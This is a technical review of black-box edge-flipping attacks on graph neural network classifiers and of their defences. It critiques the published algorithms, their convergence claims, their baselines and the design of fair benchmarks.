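For node classifiers, the settings are η = 10⁻⁴, δ = 10⁻⁶, α = 0.7 and B = 5. The following calculations are this reference's own. On Cora, where N is 2,708, η(N/δ) is about 270,800, so a margin of 0.5 multiplies u by about 135,400. Entries of u are typically 0.019 in size, so the update changes a typical entry of v by about 2,600.

No entry of v may exceed 0.3, and their sum may not exceed 1.5. The projection enforces both limits by subtracting the same amount from every entry and then clipping each to the range from 0 to 0.3. After such a large update, only the five highest entries stay above zero, and all five normally end at exactly 0.3. These are the entries where u was lowest, because v's previous values were at most 0.3, too small to matter against changes in the thousands. As explained earlier, the cost limit never has an effect.

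In the next round, adding δu changes each entry by at most a millionth, so the top five entries stay the same and the attack submits them. If they fail, the next update replaces them with the five lowest entries of the newest direction.

As long as the attack fails, each query therefore tests a new random set of five flips, and the size of the margin has almost no effect on which flips are chosen. For example, suppose that on the four-node path with a budget of one flip, the first direction is highest at the pair 1–4 and lowest at 1–2. The attack adds 1–4, and the margin falls from 7 to 1, which is close to success. The update then selects 1–2 for deletion, as it would have if the margin had risen to 13.

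The attack's behavior after a success depends on κ, but Wang and colleagues do not give its value. If κ is 0, the loss is 0 when the attack succeeds, so the update is zero and, from the second round on, the attack keeps the successful flips. If κ is larger, the loss becomes negative and the update moves the attack to another random set of flips, so it can lose a success it had already found.

The settings for whole graphs give the same result. On an average MNIST graph, with η = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and α = 0.6, the update changes a typical entry by at least 100 times the loss, and the cap is 0.4.

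Some published results don't fit this reading. Wang and colleagues report that their attack beat random flipping and that success rose with α, which shouldn't affect the choice of flips. They explain the rise by saying that a larger α enlarges the region onto which the attack projects, but the region is multiplied by 1 − α, so a larger α shrinks it. The code they released may differ in some detail from the printed algorithm.

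The effect of δ fits gradient estimation better. Success fell as δ rose from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², though it varied by no more than 10% across all the values of α and δ that Wang and colleagues tried. They attribute the fall to less accurate gradients. At δ = 10⁻², however, η(N/δ) is only 27, so when the margin is small the update may leave old flips in place, and successive queries would then test overlapping sets of flips. If the attack is really a random search, this overlap would also lower its success.

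To check whether the code uses the scores, a tester can replace the loss with a constant, say 0.5, for every failed query and run the attack again. If the success rate doesn't drop, the attack uses the scores only to tell whether it has succeeded, and would work just as well with label-only access.

### The reported results

Wang and colleagues attacked two node classifiers, a GCN and a simplified GCN called SGC, on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. They also attacked a graph classifier, a GIN, on MNIST and CIFAR10, two image collections that they turned into graphs by dividing each picture into patches of similar pixels. Each patch is a node with its coordinates as features, and the average graph has 71 nodes on MNIST and 118 on CIFAR10. In each setting they attacked 100 targets that the model had classified correctly before the attack, and they averaged all results over 30 runs.

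With 50 queries and the largest edge budgets, the attack succeeded on more than 80% of the citation targets, and on more than 90% in some settings. RL-S2V reached at most 80%. Against the GIN, the attack succeeded on about 60% of targets, compared with less than 53% for RL-S2V. As explained earlier, a gap of that size on 100 targets needs a paired test.

Wang and colleagues also compared the attacks at different numbers of queries, with only 2 flips on the citation graphs and 5 on the image graphs. RL-S2V needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for a similar success rate. With equal queries, its success rate was 10 to 20 points lower. They gave it a reward based on the same loss as their own attack, so both had score access. They don't say whether RL-S2V's count includes its training queries. RL-S2V also has a poor record as a baseline, so the comparison with random flipping would be more informative,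 but they describe the random attack in only one sentence. They don't specify how it used its 50 queries or whether it was restricted to pairs that include the target. The restriction matters because random flips anywhere in Cora would almost all miss the target's neighbourhood.

### Testing the guarantee

The paper's main theoretical guarantee is a bound on regret, which is the total loss over T queries minus the total loss from submitting the best possible flips every time. Wang and colleagues state that regret grows no faster than √N × T^(3/4). Since this is slower than T, the average excess loss per query should shrink towards zero as T grows.

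Dividing the bound by T gives √N × T^(−1/4) for the average, so halving it takes 16 times as many queries. The remark after the theorem instead gives the rate as T^(−3/4) and concludes that the attack converges faster than ZOO, whose rate is T^(−1/2). With the correct exponent of −1/4, the attack converges more slowly than ZOO.

The bound is also uninformative at realistic query counts. If the loss is a difference between two probabilities, it lies between −1 and 1, so the average excess cannot exceed 2. By this report's calculation, which ignores constants, the bound on Cora is about 20 after 50 queries. It falls below 1 only when T exceeds N², or about 7.3 million queries. Trying all 3.7 million ways to choose two flips at the target would take about half that many.

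Even this weak bound doesn't follow from the proof, for several reasons:

- The proof assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. A GNN's loss generally isn't, and Wang and colleagues leave the non-convex case to future work.
- One lemma assumes random rounding, whereas the algorithm takes the top B entries.
- The argument borrowed from Flaxman and colleagues requires the allowed region to contain a ball around the starting point. Here the attack starts at a corner of the region, because no entry of v can be negative.
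- To make the rounding error shrink, the proof sets η to R₂δ/(N√T) − δ, where R₂ is the radius of a ball that contains the allowed region. With five flips on Cora this is negative, so the attack would step in the wrong direction.

The last problem is the most serious. With any positive step size, the rounding-error term grows in proportion to T, so the bound no longer shows that the average loss approaches the best possible.

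Regret is an odd measure for an attack because it counts every failed query, while an attacker needs only one success. A search that tries 49 sets of edge flips that fail and then finds one that works has high regret, even though it achieves the attacker's goal.

### DFDA

*Derivative-free optimization adversarial attacks for graph convolutional networks* (Yang and Long, 2021) describes DFDA, an attack on single nodes that uses the scores without estimating a gradient. DFDA passes each loss to a general-purpose optimiser from the public library Nevergrad, and the optimiser proposes the next flips.

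The main design choice is how to represent the flips. In a graph with N nodes, a list with a zero or one for each node other than the target would have about 2^N possible values, nearly all of them over budget. DFDA instead uses a short list of node numbers, one for each allowed flip, and flips the link between the target and each listed node. Five flips on Cora still allow about 10¹⁷ lists, but every list that has no repeats and omits the target is within the budget. EvA later used the same idea with numbers for node pairs.

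The loss is the probability of the victim's original class minus that of the class originally ranked second, so the attack always targets the same wrong class. In each iteration, the optimiser generates three lists, and the attack tests each with one query and keeps the best. DFDA returns the best set of flips it has tried rather than the last.

Yang and Long compared five optimisers on one Cora node, with five edge flips and 100 iterations, and all five changed the node's predicted class. The final margins ranged from −0.65 to −0.75. Random search reached −0.67, matching one of the other optimisers and doing slightly better than another. They chose a genetic algorithm for the remaining experiments because its loss fell quickly and steadily. They didn't run random search on more nodes, and a test on one node where every method succeeded can't show whether another optimiser is worth using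 over random search.

The next table gives the results for 50 Cora nodes with five flips each. The query counts are three times the published iterations.

| Iterations | Queries | Nodes misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 68% |
| 25 | 75 | 82% |
| 50 | 150 | 80% |
| 100 | 300 | 94% |
| 200 | 600 | 94% |

These are poisoning results. DFDA found the flips by querying the original GCN, and Yang and Long then retrained the GCN on the altered graph before scoring the attack. With 30 to 75 queries, DFDA still reached success rates not far from those of the bandit attack with 50 queries and five flips. The set-ups differ too much to rank the attacks, but the results suggest that five flips at a Cora node are enough for most search methods to look good.

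In the evasion experiment, 100 iterations of the attack made the GCN misclassify 46% of the target nodes with two flips and 86% with either four or six. The settings list 50 target nodes, but the percentages fit 30, so each node accounts for more than three percentage points. Yang and Long also attacked GCNs with the edge-deleting and matrix-simplifying defences described earlier. With two flips, both defended models misclassified 63% of the nodes, more than the undefended GCN. Yang and Long say this is because the defences clean the graph before training, and the evasion set-up bypassed that cleaning. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the defences work. A tester who attacks a defended model should run the whole defence, including the cleaning, on every query.

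DFDA also had a higher average success rate than Nettack in 33 of 36 poisoning comparisons, across three datasets, three victim models and four edge budgets. DFDA makes about 300 queries per target and Nettack makes none, so the result mostly shows how much those queries help.

DFDA would be easy to apply to a whole-graph classifier, because its lists could hold node pairs and its loss can be computed from the class scores alone. The resulting attack would be similar to the genetic algorithm of Dai and colleagues, except that the optimiser could be swapped for another.

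### Where gradient estimation has gone since

*CLUSTER ATTACK* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021) adds fake nodes to fool a node classifier. When features are continuous, it estimates gradients for the fake nodes' features by averaging over many random directions. It chooses edges by grouping target nodes with similar weaknesses and joining each group to one fake node, to avoid an inefficient search over the adjacency matrix. Gradient estimation suits features better than edges because features can change by small amounts.

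Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that the label-only attack of Mu and colleagues, like other methods that estimate gradients, can at best match PR-BCD, which has the exact gradients. They add that their own search beats PR-BCD. The argument holds for estimates made with tiny steps. An estimate made from whole flips could in principle do better than PR-BCD, because it measures something the exact gradient misses, as the 8 and the 6 for edge 1–3 show. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest combining gradients with evolutionary search as future work.

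Outside graphs, *Position* (2026) argues that zeroth-order methods in deep learning are underexplored rather than weak, but it calls the growth of variance with dimension a fundamental bottleneck. Better-chosen directions, such as ones that change only a few coordinates, reduce the variance but can require more queries and computation. The paper warns against judging variance separately from query and computation requirements.

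However the attacker chooses directions, fifty queries with five edge flips each test at most 250 of the 2,707 node pairs that include a given Cora node, or 9%. The returned scores give no information about the other pairs unless the attacker assumes that some pairs behave alike. GRABNEL relies on this assumption when it counts node labels, so one query informs its predictions for many untested flips. The bandit attack treats every pair as a separate coordinate, so it can't generalise from tested pairs to untested ones.

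## Attacks that see only the predicted label

GRABNEL and the gradient estimators need the victim's scores to guide their search, and an attacker who sees only labels doesn't have them. As the four-node example showed, a flip that almost changes the label returns the same output as one that makes the victim more confident in it.

An attacker who sees only the predicted label learns little from a random query. If 1% of the allowed flip sets succeed, a random query returns the original label 99% of the time and provides about 0.08 bits of information on average. If only 0.1% succeed, it provides about 0.01 bits. A query that is equally likely to return either of two labels provides a full bit, so the attacker learns most near the boundary between two classes. The attacker usually finds any misclassified graph first, then works back from it towards the original.

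Akhondzadeh and colleagues get around the problem of tied candidates by attacking many nodes at once, as described earlier. But a whole-graph classifier returns only one label per submission, so nearly all candidates tie.

RL-S2V, described earlier, can learn from labels by training on many graphs. Mu and colleagues' 2021 attack works on one graph at a time. It adapts *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019), a method for images that uses a series of labels to compute a number that an optimiser can lower.

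### A distance measured with labels

The attack defines a direction by giving every node pair a value and scaling the values so that their squares add up to 1. The attacker moves along this direction by multiplying every value by the same distance, and flips each pair whose product reaches 0.5. Pairs with larger values flip first, so the direction sets the order of the flips. The attack looks for the shortest distance at which the predicted label changes.

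In the same four-node path, suppose the direction has a value of 0.8 for the pair 1–4, 0.6 for 1–3 and 0 for the rest. At a distance of 0.625, the pair 1–4 flips and the total rises to 16, but the victim still predicts "A". At 0.833, the pair 1–3 flips too, the total reaches 26, and the predicted label changes to "B". The distance for this direction is therefore 0.833.

The attacker finds this number by binary search. Suppose they know the label is "B" at a distance of 1. They query the halfway point, 0.5, and get "A", so the change lies between 0.5 and 1. A query at 0.75 returns "A" and one at 0.875 returns "B", which narrows the range to between 0.75 and 0.875. Mu and colleagues stop when the range is shorter than a set tolerance.

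On a graph, many of these queries are unnecessary. The query at 0.5 submitted the original path, because no pair had flipped yet. Every further query between 0.75 and 0.875 would resubmit one of two graphs that the victim has already classified. A program can avoid these queries by storing the labels it receives, or by searching over the ordered list of flips instead of the distance.

Binary search can also miss the nearest change. Cheng and colleagues note that it works only within a small region, and that elsewhere the attacker needs a finer search first. On graphs, a later flip can undo an earlier success. In the version of the four-node classifier that predicts "B" only for totals between 17 and 25, adding edge 1–3 changes the prediction from "A" to "B", but adding edge 2–4 as well changes it back to "A".

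### Counting flips instead of distance

A short distance doesn't always mean few flips. Mu and colleagues illustrate this with two directions over two node pairs, both with a distance of √2/2, or about 0.71. At that distance, the first direction has the values √6/4 and √2/4, about 0.61 and 0.35, so only one pair flips. The second has the value 0.5 for both pairs, so both flip.

They therefore wanted to minimise the number of values that reach 0.5. A count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a sum. If g is the distance and θᵢ the value of pair i, the objective is

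p = sum over all pairs of (g × θᵢ − 0.5),

where negative terms count as 0 and terms above 1 count as 1.

In their own example, this substitution reverses the order. The first direction scores 0.11 and the second scores 0, so minimising p favours the direction with two flips. The four-node path has the same problem:

| Values for 1–4 and 1–3 | Distance | Values at that distance | Flips | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
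| 0.80, 0.60 | 0.833 | 0.667, 0.5 | 2 | 0.167 |
| 0.71, 0.71 | 0.707 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.375, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The label can change only when a pair flips. That pair's value is then exactly 0.5, so it adds nothing to the objective p, which measures how far the earlier flips have overshot 0.5. If all the flipped pairs have equal values, p is 0 whether there are 2 of them or 40.

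If the program stores the attack's initial set of flips as ones and zeros, p starts at its lowest possible value and the optimiser cannot reduce it. The plain distance would have been a better guide here, since k equal flips have a distance of √k/2, which grows with k.

The attack still cut the average number of flips on COIL from about nine to four. This may be because the released program differs from the printed formulas. Random nudges could also explain the improvement. Once they break the tie between nine equal values, the pairs flip one by one, and the label may change after the fourth, leaving the other five unflipped.

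### Finding the first misclassified graph

The attack can't measure a distance until it has a direction that leads to a wrong label. It looks for one by flipping random pairs within one part of the graph at a time:

1. Divide the nodes into clusters that have many edges inside them and few between them. Mu and colleagues use the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for this.
2. In each cluster, draw a number between 0 and 1, flip that share of the cluster's node pairs at random, and query the victim. Make five tries for each node in the cluster.
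3. If no cluster produces a wrong label, try the pairs that link one cluster to another.
4. If that fails too, draw pairs from the whole graph.

The search keeps the misclassified graph with the fewest flips. Mu and colleagues say they search the clusters first because these contain far fewer combinations to try and because flips in different parts of the graph can interfere with one another.

They compared this order with one that starts with the links between clusters, and with a search that draws from the whole graph throughout. The table gives the initial search's success rate against a GIN, the average number of flips in graphs where it succeeded, and the average number of queries.

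| Dataset | Clusters first | Links first | Whole graph only |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 89%, 8.9 flips, 175 queries | 86%, 9.2 flips, 337 queries | 84%, 14.5 flips, 339 queries |
| IMDB | 79%, 17.3 flips, 293 queries | 79%, 17.2 flips, 279 queries | 57%, 17.6 flips, 308 queries |
| NCI1 | 88%, 12.6 flips, 437 queries | 89%, 13.4 flips, 725 queries | 59%, 43.1 flips, 463 queries |

On COIL, about 76% of the starting graphs came from flips inside a cluster. On IMDB, most came from flips between clusters, whichever part the attack searched first. Mu and colleagues think this is because dense graphs are hard to divide into clusters.

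The whole-graph search is also handicapped by the size of its draws, so the gap on NCI1, from 88% to 59%, is weaker evidence for using the graph's structure than it looks. The search draws the share of node pairs to flip uniformly between 0 and 1. With an edge budget of 0.2, which in practice means 20% of all node pairs, four out of five draws exceed the budget and can't count as successes. By contrast, a search confined to a 10-node cluster in a 30-node graph could flip every pair in the cluster and stay within the budget, because the cluster contains only 45 of the graph's 435 pairs.

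Clustering might help only because it keeps the flip sets small. One could test this by drawing flips from the whole graph but choosing the number of flips from the same range as the cluster search. Mu and colleagues don't include that version, which would need no clustering algorithm and would give the whole-graph search about five times as many useful tries for the same number of queries.

### One query per comparison

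The attack then tries to improve its starting direction by changing it slightly and checking whether p falls. Measuring p after each change takes a binary search of several queries, which is why the image attack that preceded *Sign-OPT* needed around 20,000 queries per image. Cheng and colleagues observed that the attacker only needs to know whether p has risen or fallen, which takes one query.

In the graph version, the attacker knows p for the current direction. They move along the nudged direction until its values give the same p, which they can calculate without a query, and then submit the resulting graph. If the predicted label is wrong, the nudged direction has crossed the boundary and its own p is lower, and if the label is still right, its p is higher.

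In the four-node example, the current direction has values of 0.8 and 0.6, and p is 0.167. Suppose the nudged direction has values of 0.70 and 0.71, so that it reaches the same p at a distance of about 0.83, where both values are just under 0.6. The attacker submits the path with both edges added and gets "B", so the nudge is an improvement. The nudged direction needs only the edge 1–3, but the attacker hasn't measured that yet.

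One comparison says little about hundreds of node pairs. Each step therefore tests 100 random nudges, u₁ to u₁₀₀, and gives each a sign s of −1 if it lowered p and +1 if it raised it. The gradient estimate is

(1/100) × (s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + s₁₀₀u₁₀₀),

and the attack moves the direction a small way against it.

Mu and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which puts each nudge inside the sign function, reducing its entries to +1 or −1. Cheng and colleagues warn that this discards information and slows the search. A tester who reimplements the attack should use the version above. They should also store the smallest misclassified graph found so far, because the printed algorithm returns the graph from the final step.

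After the initial search, the attack uses about 1,400 to 1,500 queries per target, enough for roughly 14 steps of 100 comparisons each. An average NCI1 molecule has about 430 node pairs, so the 100 yes-or-no answers from each step can give only a rough idea of which values to change.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Mu and colleagues describe their method as having a convergence guarantee. The theorem bounds the average size of the gradient of p, which should approach zero as the search settles. Ignoring constants, the bound has two terms. The first shrinks as the number of steps grows. The second is

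√d × √((Q + d)/Q),

where d is the number of node pairs and Q the number of nudges per step. This term never falls below √d, so the bound doesn't approach zero however many queries the attacker makes. For an average NCI1 graph with 100 nudges, it is about 48. The matching term in Cheng and colleagues' theorem is d/√Q, which at least shrinks as the attacker tests more nudges.

The theorem also assumes that the gradient of p has a limited size. To check this, Mu and colleagues estimated gradients for five IMDB graphs of 13 to 60 nodes, and all had lengths of around 0.1. By this reference's calculation, the estimator produces that number almost regardless of p. If the nudges have length 1 and the signs are random, the average of 100 of them has a length of about 1/√100, or 0.1. If every sign were correct, the length would rise only to about 0.13 on the smallest graph and 0.10 on the largest.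 The check therefore doesn't support the assumption or show that the signs contain useful information.

A tester can check whether the signs help the attack by replacing them with random ones. If the attack then ends with as many flips as before, the comparisons used to find the signs don't help.

### Results on three datasets

Mu and colleagues trained a GIN, a Graph U-Net and SAGPool, which also shrinks the graph by keeping its highest-scoring nodes. They used nine tenths of each dataset for training and attacked the correctly classified graphs in the remaining tenth. This gave 304 targets for the GIN on COIL, 77 on IMDB and 318 on NCI1. They didn't attack SAGPool or Graph U-Net on COIL, where SAGPool classified only 43% of the test graphs correctly and Graph U-Net only 31%.

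The table shows the results of the full attack against the GIN with an edge budget of 0.2. The last column shows how many queries the attack needed when every comparison used a binary search.

| Dataset | ASR | Flips per success | Queries | Queries without the one-query test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 92% | 4.3 | 1,622 | 9,859 |
| IMDB | 82% | 16.2 | 1,800 | 12,943 |
| NCI1 | 89% | 7.2 | 1,822 | 10,305 |

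These figures come from the results tables. The paper's introduction instead pairs a 92% success rate for NCI1 with the flip count for COIL, so the tables are the better source to cite.

The one-query test is the best-supported part of the design. Without it, the attack used six to seven times as many queries, while the success rates were the same and the numbers of flips differed by less than half a flip. On images, Cheng and colleagues' attack similarly needed five to ten times fewer queries than its predecessor.

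It is less clear that the optimisation is worth the extra queries. On IMDB, it used about 1,500 queries per target to raise the success rate from 79% to 82% and reduce the average number of flips from 17.3 to 16.2. On NCI1, it raised the success rate by one percentage point but reduced the average number of flips from 12.6 to 7.2. An attacker who only has to stay within the budget could stop after the initial search and save at least three quarters of the queries.

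An attacker who wants fewer flips could first try undoing them one at a time, keeping each reversal that leaves the graph misclassified. On COIL, where the starting perturbation averages nine flips, one pass would take nine queries. Unlike the full attack, this method can't replace a bad flip with a better one. The paper doesn't compare the two, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction in flips requires gradient estimation.

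The high success rate on COIL may also be partly due to its 100 classes. The attack succeeds if the victim model returns any of the 99 wrong labels, whereas IMDB and NCI1 have only one wrong label each. With more classes, a graph is more likely to be close to a decision boundary, which would help explain why four flips were usually enough.

The published results don't show how much an attacker loses by not seeing scores, because the GRABNEL experiments used different datasets and a different edge budget. Measuring this would require running both attacks on the same targets with the same limits on flips and queries.

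### The two baselines

Mu and colleagues compared their attack with RL-S2V and random flipping. On IMDB, with a budget of 0.15, their attack fooled the GIN on 72% of the targets, while RL-S2V fooled it on less than 40%.

RL-S2V couldn't use that budget as flexibly, because its number of flips must be fixed in advance. Mu and colleagues therefore ran their own attack first and gave RL-S2V the same flip rate. On an average COIL graph, a budget of 0.2 allows 44 flips, but RL-S2V was limited to about 4, the average for their attack. They also tuned RL-S2V to use a similar number of queries, between 1,728 and 1,809 per target.

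These settings reasonably test which attack succeeds more often with equal flips and queries. They don't show how well RL-S2V could do with the full budget, which a reader would normally expect a plot of success against budget to show. If RL-S2V had the same flip rate on every graph, it also couldn't use fewer flips on easy graphs and more on hard ones, as the other attack could.

RL-S2V was also slow, averaging 7,291 seconds per IMDB target, compared with 109 for the new attack. At RL-S2V's rate, the 77 targets would take six and a half days. RL-S2V is meant to train one policy and reuse it on many graphs, so such a high average suggests that the experiment gained little from reuse.

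The results for random flipping are harder to explain. On COIL, the baseline succeeded on 9.25% of the targets, with 1,621 queries for each. The whole-graph version of the initial search also flips random pairs and checks the label, yet it succeeded on 84% with 339 queries. The baseline used almost five times as many queries, so a lack of queries can't explain its much lower success rate.

The 84% probably doesn't include graphs that exceed the edge budget. On all three datasets, the whole attack has a slightly higher success rate than its initial search. The later steps can't help a target for which the search found no misclassified graph, so the extra successes probably started over budget and came within it as the attack removed flips. They would count as extra only if the initial success rates excluded graphs over the budget.

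The two searches more likely differ in how often they draw a flip rate. The initial search draws a new rate for every try. According to the paper, the baseline "first chooses a perturbation ratio uniformly at random", then flips that share of the pairs and repeats the process. If it keeps the same rate for all the tries on a target, its success rate would be at most about 20% with a budget of 0.2, or 5% with a budget of 0.05, because the attack can't succeed on any target whose rate is above the budget. This fits the 9.25% on COIL and the report that random flipping failed on all three datasets with budgets below 0.05.

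The paper's wording leaves this unclear, but the 9.25% shouldn't be quoted as the success rate of random search. The whole-graph search is a better baseline, with success rates of 84% on COIL, 57% on IMDB and 59% on NCI1. The full attack's rates are 8, 25 and 30 percentage points higher, but it uses four to six times as many queries. Some of that difference would probably disappear if the random search had the same number of queries and didn't spend most of them on graphs over the budget.

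### A detector and a filter

Mu and colleagues also tested two defences. The first is a detector, a separate GNN trained to distinguish attacked graphs from clean ones. They used three times as many graphs for training as for testing, and generated the attacked ones with their own attack.

With the largest edge budget, a GIN detector missed 48% of the attacked graphs on COIL, 39% on NCI1 and 13% on IMDB. The miss rate falls as the number of flips rises, from about 4 pairs on COIL to 16 on IMDB. A detector trained on a different attack, a gradient method with access to the weights, missed around 70% on NCI1. This figure may be more realistic, because a real defender wouldn't know which attack to expect.

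The best version of the detector on NCI1 missed 25% of the attacked graphs and flagged 20% of the clean ones. If 10 of every 1,000 submitted graphs were attacks, it would catch seven or eight of them and flag 198 clean graphs, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. Training the NCI1 detector also required about 850 attacked graphs, by this reference's estimate, and generating them would take about 39 hours at the published time per attack.

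The test covers only the final graph each attack produces. While running, an attack submits more than a thousand variations of the same graph, many with far more flips than the final version. A defender who compares successive queries might notice this pattern even if the final graph looks normal. A detector that blocked the early queries could also stop the attack from finding a starting point.

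The second defence is the filter mentioned in the first section, which simplifies the adjacency matrix before it reaches the victim model. The filter uses singular value decomposition to write the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight called a singular value. It keeps the patterns with the largest weights and discards the rest, assuming that a few edge flips mainly affect the patterns with small weights.

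When the filter kept more than about 35% of the singular values, the victim's clean accuracy did not drop much, but the attack still succeeded fairly often. When it kept fewer, the attack succeeded less often, but clean accuracy also fell, sharply for the GIN on NCI1 and COIL. Even with 95% of the singular values removed, the attack still succeeded on about 40% of the attacked NCI1 graphs.

In some cases, such extreme filtering hardly affected clean accuracy, as with SAGPool and Graph U-Net on NCI1, and the GIN's accuracy on IMDB even rose slightly. Keeping 5% leaves only one or two patterns on a 30-node molecule, so these models must have based most of their predictions on something other than the detailed arrangement of edges. Mu and colleagues add that a graph filtered this heavily may no longer belong to its original class.

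They appear to have run the attack first and then filtered the resulting graphs, instead of attacking the victim with the filter in place. That probably makes the defence look stronger than it is, as with the defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested. A label-only attack can take the filter into account without being redesigned, because it can query the filtered victim directly.

### Label-only attacks since 2021

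There appears to be no label-only attack from 2024 to 2026 that flips edges to fool a whole-graph classifier. Other researchers have adapted Mu and colleagues' method to add nodes instead. The closest recent edge attack is an earlier version of *Blackknife*, which targets node classifiers.

The later version, described above, makes no queries. The earlier version also uses a surrogate to choose rewirings, but tests them on the victim. It first submits the rewiring that the surrogate scores highest. If the predicted label doesn't change, it samples another rewiring, using the surrogate's weights, and repeats this until the label changes or it runs out of queries.

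The victim's labels never change those weights, so this last stage is a random search over a better list of candidate flips. This avoids the main difficulty of label-only access, because the attacker uses the surrogate to judge which flips are promising and needs the labels only to know when to stop.

With a budget of three edge changes, the earlier version fooled a transformer victim on 70% of the targets on ACM, 82% on DBLP and 98% on the film graph IMDB. The experiments don't separate the targets misclassified on the first submission from those that needed more submissions, so they don't show how much the predicted labels contributed to these success rates.

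RL-S2V reached 32%, 47% and 47% in the same comparison. In the later version, its results on ACM and IMDB (given earlier) are much lower, even though the budget there counts whole rewirings and so allows more changes. This discrepancy is another reason to distrust RL-S2V as a baseline.

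## Choosing classifiers, datasets and targets for a fair comparison

Researchers who propose an attack usually choose the classifiers, datasets and targets they test it on, and these choices can raise or lower its success rate by ten points or more. Ngo and colleagues measured this effect for node classifiers by testing seven attacks with the same procedure. None of these attacks queries the victim classifier, so their ranking is little evidence of how query attacks compare. Most of the procedure can also be used for whole-graph classifiers.

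### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark covers six published attacks (Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack) and the simple baseline L1D-RND. The published attacks choose their flips using a surrogate, which is a simplified GCN for SGA and an ordinary GCN for the rest. The victims are nine defended classifiers and four undefended ones. The undefended classifiers are a GCN, a GIN, GraphSAGE, which learns how to combine neighbours' vectors, and PNA, which combines them in several ways at once.

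Four of the six datasets are citation graphs: Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and the much larger OGB-Arxiv. The other two, Chameleon and Squirrel, are Wikipedia graphs in which neighbours usually belong to different classes.

For each dataset and victim, the procedure has four steps:

1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and do this five times.
2. On each split, train the victim with every combination of settings from a fixed list, and keep the combination with the highest validation accuracy. For a GCN there are 2,187 combinations, from three values for each of seven settings, such as the number of layers.
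3. Retrain the victim three times with those settings.
4. Each time, pick 50 test nodes that the victim classifies correctly, and attack each one with budgets of one to five changes.

Ngo and colleagues tuned the surrogates in the same way, using only unmodified data. Most of the published rates are averages over 750 attacks (5 splits × 3 runs × 50 targets). OGB-Arxiv has a single split because of its size.

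They count 453,461 experiments, each a single training run, but their breakdown adds up to about 433,000 by this reference's calculation. The larger figure includes the 14,151 combinations of settings as if they were extra runs, and it includes 9,000 runs for one part of the study where the breakdown lists 2,250. Nearly four fifths of the runs were for tuning.

### Which targets to attack

Many earlier studies followed the Nettack paper in targeting the 10 correctly classified nodes with the highest margins, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 at random. Most nodes in a citation graph have few edges, so such a sample contains few well-connected ones. Ngo and colleagues instead took 10 nodes from each of five groups: highest degree, lowest degree, highest margin, lowest margin and random.

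The number of edges at a target strongly affects how often attacks succeed. The table gives the average success rates of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD against the four undefended victims.

| Edges at the target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

Part of the reason is that, as noted earlier, a fixed number of changes is a harsher test for a node with few edges.

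Including degree in the selection lowered success rates by 9.8 points on average. The drop was about 7 points on Cora and Citeseer and 15 on PubMed, and it reached 27 points in one setting. The ranking of the attacks changed less, and no attack's average rank against any victim moved by more than 1.7 places out of seven. A study that used the older selection could therefore rank the attacks roughly correctly but badly overstate their success rates.

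The new selection has the opposite bias if its average is used to estimate the success rate for a typical node. Cora has about 2,166 test nodes, so the ten with the highest degree are 0.5% of them, yet they make up a fifth of the targets. Suppose an attack fools 90% of ordinary nodes and 10% of well-connected ones, which are 5% of the graph. Its success rate over the whole graph is 86%, but a sample with equal numbers of both would give 50%. The five groups help show where an attack fails, but it would be better to report their results separately or weight them by each group's share of the graph.

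A whole-graph classifier has no target node, so the finding about degree doesn't transfer directly. The closest counterpart is the size of the target graph. A larger graph's predicted class may be harder to change, but an edge budget set as a share of the edges also allows more flips. A tester can measure the effect of size by sorting the correctly classified test graphs by number of edges, dividing them into four equal groups and drawing 25 targets from each. Because the groups are equal, the unweighted average over all 100 targets still represents the correctly classified test graphs.

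### Tuning the victims and the attacks

Ngo and colleagues repeated the attacks on victims with fixed settings to see what tuning does. The success rates differed by about 5 points on average, but in individual cases the tuned victim was up to 21 points more vulnerable or up to 19 points less. Tuned victims were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, while a tuned GraphSAGE was harder to attack on PubMed.

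Tuning also changed the ranking more than the choice of targets did. Tuning GIN and GraphSAGE lowered L1D-RND, the simplest attack, by an average of 2.7 places, so it would have looked much more competitive against untuned classifiers. These effects don't depend on how an attack chooses its flips, so they probably apply equally to query attacks. The size of the effect on whole graphs must be tested separately.

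Published results on whole-graph classification compare classifiers that differ in several ways at once. The GCN of Wan and colleagues has three layers, 16 hidden units and a readout that takes the maximum over nodes. Their GIN has five layers, 64 hidden units and a readout that sums over nodes. If one is more robust, the cause could be the message passing, the readout or the size. Tuning both over the same set of options, including the readout, would make the comparison fairer.

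The tester should fix the tuning rule before running any attack and report each victim's clean accuracy. ASR leaves out the graphs a classifier already gets wrong. On IMDB-M, which has three classes, Wan and colleagues' GCN classified only 50.5% of the graphs correctly before any attack, so even with a low ASR it would still be wrong on about half of them.

Attacks on one victim can all have the same targets, but comparing victims is harder because they misclassify different graphs. If a GCN classifies 76 of 150 test graphs correctly and a Graph U-Net 83, which is roughly what their accuracies on IMDB-M imply, they could share as few as 9 correct graphs or as many as 76. Using only the shared graphs makes the comparison fair, but these are likely to be the clearest examples, with large margins, so the ASR will probably be lower than on each victim's own targets. Both ASRs are worth reporting.

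Each attack also needs the same tuning effort. The tester could try 20 settings for each attack on 10 validation graphs, with up to 1,000 queries per graph, for a total of up to 200,000 queries per attack and victim. Even random search needs tuning, since the number of flips in each draw can decide whether it works at all. If the new attack gets 20 trials and the others run with default settings, some of its lead may come from the tuning.

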